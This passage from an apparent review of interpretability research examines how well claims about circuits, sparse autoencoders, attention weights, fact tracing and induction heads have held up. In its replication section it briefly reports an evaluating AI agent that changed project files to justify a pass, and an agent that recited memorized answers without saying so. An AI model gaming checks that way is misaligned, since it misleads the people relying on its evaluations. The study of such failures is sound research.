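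The other strategy starts with an algorithm. For example, XOR means "A or B, but not both". A researcher might guess that one neuron carries "A or B" and another carries "not both", and test this by patching. Suppose the inputs are 0 and 0, and the researcher replaces the "A or B" neuron's activation with its value for the inputs 1 and 1. Both pairs of inputs normally give 0, but if the guess is right, the patched network should output 1, because "A or B" and "not both" are now both true. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms and found 159 ways to place them in the network with a perfect score, including some for each algorithm.

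These totals exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. The paper gives more detail for a second network of the same size, where only four of 56 formulas for XOR had a perfect placement, so the swaps did rule out most candidates. The four form two pairs, and the formulas within each pair differ only in which activations they label 0 and which 1. One pair just adds a redundant step to the other. The location is still ambiguous, though, because two neurons both carry "A or B".

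The same network has 114,230 interpretations under the first strategy, and some of these come from the choice of cutoff. In one circuit, a neuron computes "not both" with a cutoff of −0.003 and "neither" with a cutoff of 0.321. The neuron therefore has three levels of activation, for zero, one and two inputs equal to 1. A researcher who allowed three values could say that it counts the ones. Requiring every neuron to be either 0 or 1 created an ambiguity that isn't in the network.

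Even with more careful counting, several explanations can fit the same network. When Méloux and colleagues widened their networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one interpretation, and fewer than 2% had only one perfect placement of an algorithm. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed. Nobody can do such a count on a language model, so we don't know how the number changes at that scale.

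### Three explanations for shuffling cards

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to combine permutations. A permutation of five objects is a way of reordering them, like a particular shuffle of five cards, and there are 120 of them. The network receives two shuffles, a and b, and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing both. Modular addition is the same kind of task, with rotations of a clock hand instead of shuffles.

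Mathematicians can assign a matrix M to each shuffle so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining shuffles. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them in its hidden layer, and gives each possible answer c the score

score(c) = trace( M(a) · M(b) · M(c)⁻¹ )

The trace of a matrix is the sum of the numbers on its diagonal. For the 4×4 matrices that the networks learned most often, the trace is one less than the number of cards left in place. If c is the right answer, doing a and b and then undoing c leaves all five cards in place, so c scores 4. A wrong answer leaves at most three cards in place, so it scores at most 2.

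The evidence for this formula looked strong. In the network Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the formula, with its two kinds of matrices, explained 84.8% of the variance in the output scores. They could also recover the matrices from the hidden activations almost exactly. When they removed the part of the activations that carried the product of the 4×4 matrices, the loss rose from nearly zero to 7.55, well above the 4.8 of random guessing. They found the same signs in networks of two architectures trained on seven groups (sets of operations like these).

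In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with five and six cards and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that almost every neuron's input took only a few values. Each value corresponded to a coset, which is a set of shuffles that have something in common, such as moving the card in position 1 to position 5.

An idealized neuron shows how this helps. The first shuffle contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 when it moves the card in position 1 to position 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, respectively. The second contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 when the card it moves to position 5 comes from position 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, respectively. If the first shuffle moves a card from 1 to 2 and the second moves it from 2 to 5, the contributions are 2 and −2, which cancel. The contributions cancel only if the card from position 1 ends up in position 5, so when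 the neuron is active, the network can rule out every answer that puts the card there. With enough such neurons, only one answer remains.

We can't tell from the output scores which of the two explanations is right. If we apply a and b and then undo c, the cards left in place are those that c puts in the same position as a and b together, and their number is the trace plus one. A network that counts matching cards therefore produces the same pattern of scores as one that multiplies matrices. Stander and colleagues argued that most of the earlier evidence fits both explanations, and reported finding no matrix multiplication in the hidden layer, except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers.

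They then tested their own explanation with interventions, and the results matched their predictions. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53, in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. This task has no useful cosets because 53 is prime, so the explanation can't be right for these networks.

| Intervention | Accuracy, five cards | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
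|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the embeddings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The last intervention also lowered the loss in both kinds of network. Stander and colleagues had counted that drop in loss as evidence for cosets and against matrices. In terms of Bayes' rule, q was high, meaning the results were likely even if the coset explanation was false. The interventions could have refuted that explanation, but their results did little to support it.

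### What decided between them

Wu and colleagues found structure that both earlier groups had missed. In their account, the network learns a small set of vectors, and multiplying by any of the matrices only reorders the set. For five cards, these can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, one for each card, so that shuffling the cards shuffles the vectors. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors. This explains both Chughtai and colleagues' finding that the neurons' weights are built from matrix entries and Stander and colleagues' finding that the weights take only a few values. It also specifies how the neurons work together, which Chughtai and colleagues had treated as a black box.

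Chughtai and colleagues were puzzled that their networks learned one kind of 4×4 matrix much more often than another of the same size. The new account also explains this difference. According to Wu and colleagues, a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common kind and at least 100 for the rare one.

To test the account, they turned it into a compact proof, a guarantee of the network's accuracy that takes less computation than trying every input:

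1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate the margin by which the right answer beats every other answer in the idealized network. If the explanation is right, the margin is the same for every pair of shuffles, so one pair is enough.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count the pairs of shuffles for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must get all of them right.

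A vague explanation gives a poor guarantee because the proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves open. Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on five cards, and their explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them. Computing the guarantee took about a third of the time needed to check all 14,400 pairs. The coset explanation guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network.

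The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wu and colleagues had to translate an informal explanation into a proof, and they acknowledge that they may have been too pessimistic. Their own explanation also gave no useful guarantee for about half the networks. They inspected these networks and found that many deviated from the explanation, for example by lacking some of the pairs of vectors. This counts in favor of the method, because it gave low scores to networks that nobody yet understood. A good guarantee still doesn't prove that an explanation is unique, because another explanation could give an equally good guarantee just as quickly.

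Wider testing did not settle the matter, which is the most useful lesson for someone judging a sweeping theory. Chughtai and colleagues had checked seven groups and two architectures, but most of their measurements would have been the same under the rival explanation.

### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds and sizes

If a model has one true list of features and SAEs find it, two SAEs trained on the same activations should produce the same list. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 32,768 directions each on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random seed. They paired every direction in one SAE with a direction in the other to maximize average similarity. They counted a direction as shared if the pairing was the same for the encoder and the decoder, with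 a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their directions. Among nine SAEs with different seeds, about 35% of the directions in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 directions each shared only 30%.

The exact cutoff of 0.7 matters less because most pairs were either very similar or quite different. Some of the directions that appeared in only one SAE were also interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its closest counterpart in the other SAE had a vague description that scored 0.56. Any single SAE therefore probably misses many interpretable features.

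How many directions SAEs share depends heavily on the type of SAE. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of directions were shared, but they used smaller SAEs with a different activation function. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that this older design is more stable. They also found that longer training increased the overlap and that adding directions reduced it. The effect of adding directions makes it less likely that larger SAEs will converge on the true list.

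A shared seed can also make SAEs look more consistent than they are. One study matched features between neighboring layers of Gemma 2 and got good results, but Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers that every SAE in the collection it used had started from the same seed.

SAEs of different sizes can also give different explanations of the same network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find a complete list of features that can't be broken down further. By combining SAEs of different sizes, they showed that the lists are incomplete. They also trained a second SAE on the directions of a first one, and found that directions in a large SAE often split into combinations of directions from a smaller one. A direction for "Einstein", for instance, might split into directions for physics, fame and Germany.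 We could call either "Einstein" or its parts the real features, and we can't use the reconstruction error to decide between them. Leask and colleagues suggest looking for other ways to find basic units, or choosing the size of an SAE to suit the task.

### A map that fits any algorithm

In the XOR network, each part of the algorithm had to match particular neurons. In larger models, researchers usually allow a variable to be spread over many neurons. They use an alignment map to rewrite a layer's activations in new coordinates. They then swap some of these coordinates between two inputs and convert the result back into activations. A popular method, distributed alignment search (DAS), trains the map to make the swaps succeed and restricts it to rotations.

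The definition of a match doesn't require the map to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if any reversible map is allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm that gives the same outputs. The assumptions include that different inputs produce different activations in each layer, and that for every possible output, each layer has some activation that leads to it.

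These assumptions roughly explain why the result holds. Since every input has its own activation, a flexible enough map can work like a lookup table that identifies the input and returns whatever the algorithm would have computed by that point. After a swap, the map looks up the output the algorithm now requires and gives an activation that leads to it. The swap succeeds every time because the map itself carries out the algorithm's computation.

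Experiments showed that this happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps on language models with random weights and reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the task with Mary and John, even though these models can't do the task. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do it either. An earlier study of small networks that compare pairs of objects had found that the first layer was the easiest to match to the proposed algorithms. With more powerful maps, this difference disappeared.

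More encouragingly, simpler maps were enough to get a perfect score as training progressed. So the complexity of the map does carry information about what the network has learned, even when the score doesn't. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Allowing only linear maps avoids the theorem, but it assumes that the network stores the relevant variables linearly, which is itself a version of the linear representation hypothesis.

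### The dispute over illusory subspaces

Even a linear map can be misleading. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argued that patching a direction can change the output through a path the network doesn't normally use. They called this an interpretability illusion.

Three hidden neurons are enough to show the problem. For an input x, let the activations be (x, 0, x), and let the output be twice the second neuron plus the third. The network returns x, which comes entirely from the third neuron. The first neuron also equals x but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero.

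Now patch the direction v that weights the first two neurons equally, so v = (1, 1, 0)/√2:

new = base + (v·source − v·base) v

If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the patch changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The first neuron supplied the information, the second supplied the effect on the output, and the patch connected them. Patching either neuron alone leaves the output at 1. But we would also expect an output of 5 if the direction carried the input to the output.

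Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues, several of whom had helped develop DAS, replied in 2024. They argued that explanations most people would find intuitive and desirable can also meet the technical definition of an illusion, so a test based on that definition would reject good explanations too. They attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how that team had trained and evaluated DAS. According to Méloux and colleagues' summary of the exchange, Wu and colleagues also pointed out that DAS explanations still predict and control the model's behavior.

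Méloux and colleagues consider the debate resolved once each side states what an explanation is for. That is mostly right for the three-neuron example, where it is correct to claim only that changing this direction changes the output, but wrong to claim that the network uses the direction on ordinary inputs, because the second neuron is zero on all of them. In a real model the harmless and harmful cases are harder to separate, since a direction the network does use can also have a component that later layers ignore. So even if the two sides agree on the goal, they still disagree about which test to use.

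### The argument from non-uniqueness

These cases suggest a general argument against explanations of mechanisms:

1. An explanation of a network's mechanism specifies which algorithm the network carries out and where.
2. If two explanations of the same behavior, at the same level of detail, specify different algorithms or different locations, at most one of them is right.
3. The field's usual tests often pass many such explanations.
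4. Passing these tests is therefore not enough to show that an explanation is right.

The argument is sound where its third premise holds, and researchers have shown that it holds for small networks and for very flexible maps. The argument doesn't show that networks have no mechanism, or that no test could find it. We know every weight in the XOR network, and a better explanation did emerge for the card networks. The second premise is weaker than it looks, because explanations that seem to conflict may be partial descriptions of the same thing, as Chughtai's and Stander's partly were.

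Some researchers reply that a class of explanations is enough. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions. Joshi and colleagues describe identifiability as recovering what stays the same across a class, not as finding a unique truth. This works if every explanation in the class gives the same answer to the question being asked. If a developer wants to know whether a model checks for signs that it is being tested before it answers, and only half the explanations include such a check, the class doesn't answer the question.

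Another reply is to restrict which explanations or maps count, for example by preferring the smallest circuit or allowing only rotations. Any such rule leaves fewer candidates, but it needs a reason beyond convenience. Méloux and colleagues doubt that a circuit is wrong just because it has one more neuron than its rival, and in their experiments simplicity didn't single out one explanation. They see more promise in stricter causal standards, which require an explanation to account for everything in the network, including the parts it leaves out. The compact proofs follow a similar principle, since anything an explanation leaves open weakens the guarantee.

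Requiring a map to generalize to new cases is a stronger defense against maps that work like lookup tables. A map that has memorized its training examples should fail on names or sentence types it hasn't seen. But the theorem concerns maps that cover every input, so although testing on new inputs limits which maps a researcher is likely to find by training, it doesn't limit which maps exist. Small tasks may also have no new inputs left to test. Stander and colleagues had access to every pair of shuffles, and the revealing test came from a different task, addition modulo 53.

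The last reply is to judge explanations by how useful they are. If a steering vector reliably reduces refusals, or an SAE direction helps a developer find a bug, it may not matter that another direction would have worked too. This is a reasonable standard for a tool that people can keep checking. But two explanations that work equally well today can lead to different predictions about the untested cases that a sweeping theory covers. For example, with flexible enough maps, a matrix algorithm and a coset algorithm could fit equally well on every pair of shuffles, but only the matrix algorithm makes sense for addition modulo 53.

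## Earlier claims that failed, narrowed or held

Two explanations can fit one network equally well but differ in how well they fit another. This has now happened with many broad claims in interpretability research.

Reading that record requires agreed definitions. After a counterexample, an author tends to say that the claim was refined and a critic that it was refuted. They can settle the matter if they first write down the claim in its original words and agree on its scope and strength. Three outcomes are then possible:

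- A claim has held if researchers other than its authors tested it on networks or data outside the original sample, the test could have gone against it, and the results matched.
- A claim has narrowed if a counterexample falls within its original scope, or if the evidence supports only a weaker kind of claim, but a smaller version still makes predictions that come true.
- A claim has failed if its main prediction is wrong in ordinary cases and no smaller version explains what the original was meant to explain.

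A claim that has not failed, narrowed or held is still open. By these definitions, the information bottleneck theory failed, although some networks do compress. Hedging affects how much blame authors deserve, but not how their claim is classified. If a paper proposes that something may be true of all models, and it turns out to be true of only some, the claim has narrowed even though the authors made no mistake.

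### The three claims of "Zoom In"

In 1839 Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells. Biologists still accept two of them, including that the cell is the basic unit of living things. The third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues took Schwann as their model in 2020, arguing that it is worth stating a strong version of a belief even if it may be false. They claimed that:

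1. features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions,
2. weights connect features into circuits,
3. analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

They also claimed that researchers can rigorously study and understand both features and circuits.

"Zoom In" drew its best evidence for the first claim from neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curves. The paper gives seven arguments that they do. In one, the researchers slowly rotated an image that activated one neuron, and that neuron stopped firing as the neuron for the next orientation started. In another, they set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, using only their understanding of the algorithm. The result behaved much like the original, which would be hard to achieve if their understanding were wrong.

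The claim that features correspond to directions has narrowed. Many features do, but language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. The claim that features are fundamental units has less support, because sparse autoencoders of different sizes split the same activations into different units, and nobody has shown that one set is more basic than the others.

The second claim has held, partly because it is modest. Olah and colleagues said that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. Other groups have since found circuits in language models and confirmed parts of them with interventions. How well they understand these circuits is less clear. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues re-examined an attention head in Pythia-160M that earlier researchers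 had labeled a "previous-token" head. On 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

Haklay and colleagues also tested whether heads that researchers had grouped together do the same job. If they do, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. The team scored the groupings from −1 to 1, where a positive score means that heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. Published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on five tasks, and random ones between −0.18 and −0.28. The published groups therefore reflect real similarities between heads, but they are not sharply separated.

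### How many neurons recur

Olah and colleagues called their evidence for universality anecdotal. They had seen a few simple features, such as curve detectors, in several vision models. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, measured universality in language models that differed only in their random seed. They ran 100 million tokens through five copies of GPT-2 medium and looked for the best match in the other four copies for each neuron in the first. To correct for chance matches, they subtracted a null baseline:

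excess correlation = average over the other copies of (best match among real neurons − best match among randomly mixed neurons)

Each "randomly mixed neuron" is a random weighted sum of the real neurons in a layer. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, about 1.3%, had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and was 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they had no principled way to choose the cutoff, and the usual summary of "1–5%" depends on it. They also compared models with the same architecture and training data, which are the most favorable conditions, so the share is probably lower between models that differ more.

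This result counts against theories about individual neurons, but it doesn't directly test the third claim, which is about features. Two networks could have identical features in rotated coordinates and still share almost no neurons. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four meanings of universality, and the evidence differs for each.

| Kind of universality | What two networks would share | Evidence so far |
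|---|---|---|
| Functional | Outputs | Common, but uninformative about the inside |
| Algorithmic | The steps of the calculation | False in general, since some transformers learn Clock and others Pizza |
| Representational | The information in their activations | Partial, and better for coarse similarities than fine ones |
| Implementation | Parts with the same specialized job | A few percent of neurons, and some kinds of attention head |

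The neurons that do recur are usually easy to interpret. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, Gurnee and colleagues found a recurring neuron that responds to the letter and to tokens starting with it. A broader pattern was more stable than the individual neurons. From about the middle of the network onward, more and more neurons each raise the probability of a particular set of tokens, and near the end many neurons instead lower the probability of such a set. This pattern appeared in all five copies of GPT-2 medium and largely held in five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

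Newer evidence suggests that recurring neurons are also important. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that they appear early in training and that more than 90% of those in the last layers remain universal as training continues. Setting them to zero changed the model's predictions considerably, but doing the same to all the other neurons had very little effect. The second result is surprising and needs an independent check, because if recurring neurons are as rare as Gurnee and colleagues found, a model could lose nearly all its MLP neurons with little change to its predictions.

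The most impressive support comes from biology. Olah and colleagues suggested that artificial networks might reveal features that biologists had not yet found in brains, and their candidate was a detector for boundaries between finely and coarsely patterned areas. In 2023 Zhiwei Ding and colleagues reported neurons in the mouse visual cortex whose receptive fields divide along such boundaries. One match can't establish universality, but the prediction could easily have been wrong. The third claim has narrowed to the statement that some features and parts recur, and researchers can't yet predict which.

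### Attention weights as explanations

Before transformers became standard, many language systems used a recurrent network with an attention layer. The layer gave each word a weight, and the network based its decision on the weighted average of the words' activations. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heat map and treated the highlighted words as the reasons for the decision.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this assumption in two ways. They first compared attention weights with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes when the word is left out. The rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure was only 0.37 on IMDb film reviews and about 0.1 on posts about hockey and baseball, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. In a simpler network without recurrence, both correlations were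 about 0.65. The recurrent network's correlations were probably lower because it mixes information from neighboring words into each activation, so the weight on "waste" also reflects the words around it.

Jain and Wallace then looked for different attention weights that would give the same output. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste". They constructed weights that highlighted "was" instead, and the network's output stayed at 0.01, which is strongly negative. They argued from identifiability that since both words can't be the main reason, neither heat map explains the decision.

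Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the first test convincing but rejected the second. Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights by hand, separately for each review, without changing the part of the network that computes them, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers one possible explanation among others, because an average IMDb review has 179 words and a model can combine that many activations into a yes-or-no answer in many ways.

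"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed several better tests of Jain and Wallace's claim. One gave every word the same attention weight. This hardly hurt accuracy on two sets of news texts, so attention could not explain much there, whichever side was right. Another retrained the network with eight random seeds to measure how much the attention weights vary from seed to seed. On some medical records they varied so much that the alternative weights Jain and Wallace had found no longer looked unusual.

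Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained complete networks to give the usual answers with very different attention weights. They succeeded, but these weights differed less from the usual ones than the handmade weights had. To test whether the new weights were as informative, they gave them to a simple network that sees each word without its context. The table shows that network's F1 scores, which measure accuracy and are at best 1.

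| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Anemia records | Film sentences | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weight for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Alternative attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned itself, so they carry information about which words matter. The alternative weights were much worse on three tasks but just as good on the anemia records, which is the situation Jain and Wallace had warned about. Whether attention has a credible alternative as an explanation therefore depends on the task.

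Researchers have continued to disagree about whether attention can explain a model's output. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method for training alternative weights did not produce different ones for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, concluded that attention maps don't improve people's trust in and reliance on a model enough to serve as explanations. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argue that the formal case against attention as an explanation in transformers is incorrect, and that one component of the attention matrix has a causal role. Some of this disagreement is about what counts as an explanation, since an attention map can be accurate without helping a user.

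The broad assumption that attention weights explain a network's decisions has narrowed. The weights often contain information about which words matter, but a heat map alone doesn't show why a network made its decision. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) cites Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply in support of using attention scores to explain predictions about legal cases. But the reply supports testing the weights on each new task, so citing it doesn't replace that testing.

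### Facts in the middle layers

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where a language model stores a fact such as the location of Seattle's Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, has three steps:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record all the activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
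3. Repeat the noisy run many times, each time restoring one activation from the first run, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back.

As expected, restoring late activations at the end of the prompt helped recover the right answer, because the model calculates its output from them. More surprisingly, restoring middle-layer activations at the last token of the subject also helped. In GPT-2 XL, the noise reduced the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the activation at this token in layer 15 of 48 brought back 8.7 of those points. Further tests suggested that this recovery depended on the MLPs at this position rather than the attention heads.

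Meng and colleagues then changed the weights of one middle-layer MLP so that the model would give a new answer. The edits usually carried over to paraphrases and left most other facts alone. The researchers took this as confirmation that middle-layer MLPs play an important role in storing facts.

The success of the edits supports this conclusion only if edits at other layers would probably have failed. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by tracing individual facts, mainly in the language model GPT-J, and editing them at various layers. Edits often worked well at layers where tracing had found little. The choice of layer explained about 95% of the variation in the standard edit's success, and adding the tracing result for each fact barely increased that figure. In terms of Bayes' rule, q was high, because an edit in the middle layers was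 likely to work wherever the fact was stored.

Hase and colleagues then tried variants of the editing problem, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing noticeably helped predict editing success in only one variant, where the edited model had to give the right answer despite noise in the subject. That variant closely resembles tracing, and even there the choice of layer predicted success far better.

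Both sets of experiments can be right, because tracing shows which activations can carry the fact to the output on a given prompt, while editing shows where new information can override the old answer. All layers add to the same list of numbers, so an edit can succeed without changing the weights that held the original fact. The idea that tracing shows where to edit has failed. The claim about where facts are stored has narrowed to one about which activations carry them, and Meng and colleagues' editing method works regardless of where facts are stored.

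### Induction heads and in-context learning

An induction head continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. If "Harry Potter" occurs early in a story and "Harry" appears again later, the head makes "Potter" more likely as the next token. To make this possible, a head in an earlier layer marks each position with the token before it. The induction head then attends to the position marked "Harry" and copies the token there, "Potter".

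Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text better. They measured this ability as the difference in prediction error between the 500th and 50th tokens of a text. It improved abruptly early in training, just as induction heads formed. Ordinary one-layer models, which can't build this two-step mechanism, showed no such jump. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the mechanism needed only one layer, one-layer models also improved abruptly.

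These are good tests because each could have contradicted the theory. In small models without MLPs, ablating the induction heads also removed most of the in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational, and Olsson and colleagues called their overall evidence preliminary and indirect.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt (2025) compared two rival explanations for in-context learning, induction heads and function vector heads. Function vector heads produce a summary of the task. If a prompt lists words and their opposites, a researcher can add the output of these heads to the activations for a new word, and the model will tend to give that word's opposite even with no examples in the new prompt. Yin and Steinhardt ablated both kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Some heads scored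 high as both kinds, so they also ran the ablations with those heads left intact. Accuracy on tasks with a few examples in the prompt depended mainly on function vector heads, especially in the larger models.

They also found that many function vector heads had started out as induction heads earlier in training. So another possible reason in-context learning improves when induction heads form is that they are a step toward function vector heads, which later contribute most to it.

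The two papers measured different things. A model can get better at predicting the 500th token by copying names and phrases, without inferring a task from examples. But Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis covered in-context learning in general, so it has narrowed. The claim that transformers with at least two layers form induction heads has held. Anthropic researchers described these heads in 2021, and a year later another group found them in GPT-2 small while studying the sentences about Mary and John.

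### Rerunning published work

In each of these cases, someone chose a particular claim to re-examine. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) worked more systematically in *The Story is Not the Science*. They built an AI agent that reads a project's report, runs its code and fills in a checklist, and they applied it to 30 interpretability projects. More than 90% failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check, such as whether the conclusions match the results.

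AI agents produced 20 of the 30 projects that Bai and colleagues evaluated, and people wrote the other ten. A project could fail because of one missing software package, and it passed a check only if it passed in all three runs. The results therefore don't show that 90% of interpretability papers can't be reproduced. The human projects included the studies by Gurnee and colleagues and by Meng and colleagues, but Bai and colleagues did not give an overall verdict on each paper.

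One human project reported testing whether a method for erasing knowledge could withstand attacks, but the code for the attacks was missing. An AI agent that repeated the work on Mary and John concluded that its results "strongly" supported its hypothesis, although its circuit achieved −4.2% of the model's performance. Six of the ten human projects adequately reported statistical uncertainty for their main results, but none of the 20 AI projects did.

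The checks for generality were lenient, since one successful example on a new model was enough. The evaluating agent found 67 of the 87 problems human experts had found, plus 51 they had missed, but in early runs it sometimes changed a project's files to justify a pass.

In *Mechanist*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) had AI systems test claims from 16 recent papers. The systems were given each claim but not the paper or its code, and had to design their own experiments. Human experts gave the best system 87% for its use of data, 83% for experimental design, 92% for execution and 87% for analysis. These percentages measure how well the system did the work, not how many claims held, so a run that contradicted the original paper could still score well if it explained the difference plausibly. An ordinary coding agent scored about 9 to 13 points lower, partly because it replaced difficult methods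 with easier ones. When a weak agent fails to replicate a claim, the fault may therefore lie with the agent rather than the claim.

A successful replication can also mislead, because the agent may have memorized the published answer. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that ran experiments to explain what each part of a known circuit does. Its explanations matched human ones fairly well on six tasks. But when they asked the same model about the Mary-and-John circuit without letting it run experiments, it listed specific attention heads and their roles from memory. During the experiments, the agent had not reported recognizing the task and had mostly avoided the original paper's vocabulary, so the problem was easy to miss.

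Haklay and colleagues tested whether the agent was reasoning or remembering by mixing the experimental results with shuffled ones, which shouldn't have affected an agent that was only reciting. Performance barely changed until the shuffled results made up about 70% of the mixture, and then it dropped substantially. So memory can't explain all of the agent's performance, but the results with less noise are ambiguous, because the agent may have either remembered the answer or inferred it despite the noise. On another task, the model guessed an algorithm close to the published one without any experiments. A better test of such agents would use unpublished circuits, or models that researchers have altered so that the published answer is wrong.

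### The main cases

The years in this table run from the first prominent statement of a claim to the result that determined its outcome, though people often kept arguing afterward.

| Claim | Outcome | What exposed or confirmed it | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks represent all features as directions | Narrowed to many features | Scope: circular and spiral features | 2 |
| Networks generalize because they compress their inputs | Failed | Severe test: networks that did one without the other | 1 |
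| Saliency maps show what a network relies on | Narrowed to some methods | Null baseline: random weights | 4 |
| Sparse autoencoders find a model's own features | Narrowed to some useful directions | Null baselines and identifiability | 2 |
| Networks converge on one model of reality | Narrowed to coarse similarities | Measurement settings | 2 |
| Networks that track position develop grid cells | Narrowed to certain outputs and settings | Training settings | 4 |
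| Transformers learn the Clock algorithm for modular addition | Narrowed to one algorithm among several | Training settings | Under 1 |
| Networks contain circuits that people can study | Held | Severe test: interventions by other groups | 2 |
| Similar features and circuits form across models | Narrowed to some of them | Null baseline and training settings | 4 |
| Attention weights show why a network decided | Narrowed to a partial clue | Competing measures and identifiability | 3 |
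| Tracing a fact shows where to edit it | Failed | Severe test: edits at other layers | 1 |
| Transformers with two or more layers form induction heads | Held | Severe test: a search in other models | 1 |
| Induction heads cause most in-context learning | Narrowed, especially for learning from examples | Competing explanation: function vector heads | 3 |

### Why the table gives no failure rate

Only two of the 13 claims held, but that rate can't be generalized to all interpretability claims, because the table contains famous, broad ones that attracted critics. Most papers make smaller claims that nobody has retested, and a replication that confirms a result is harder to publish than one that overturns it. The count also depends on how the claims are divided. If the two rows on induction heads were combined into one claim, it would count as narrowed, and only one claim in the table would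 have held.

For a similar reason, the years in the table make the typical time to settle a claim look shorter than it is. The table includes only settled claims, so claims that take ten years to settle are missing.

In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration estimated how often psychology findings replicate by repeating 100 studies from three journals under a common protocol. Nearly all the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. Interpretability researchers could do something similar by listing every paper from one year's conferences that makes a general claim and testing a random sample. For each claim, authors and critics would first agree on the wording and the decisive test.

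### What the claims that held have in common

The two claims that held were easier to confirm because each was about whether something exists or forms, not whether it is the only cause of anything. One well-tested circuit is enough to show that circuits exist, but it provides little evidence about whether researchers can explain a whole model.

The claim about induction heads is more impressive because it covers a very large class of networks. It also comes with a test that takes little compute and works on almost any language model. A researcher feeds the model a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of it, and checks whether a head, during the copy, attends to the token that came after the current one in the original. A random sequence has no grammar or meaning, so the head can't get a high score by responding to those instead. The theory also predicts that ordinary one-layer models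 won't have induction heads.

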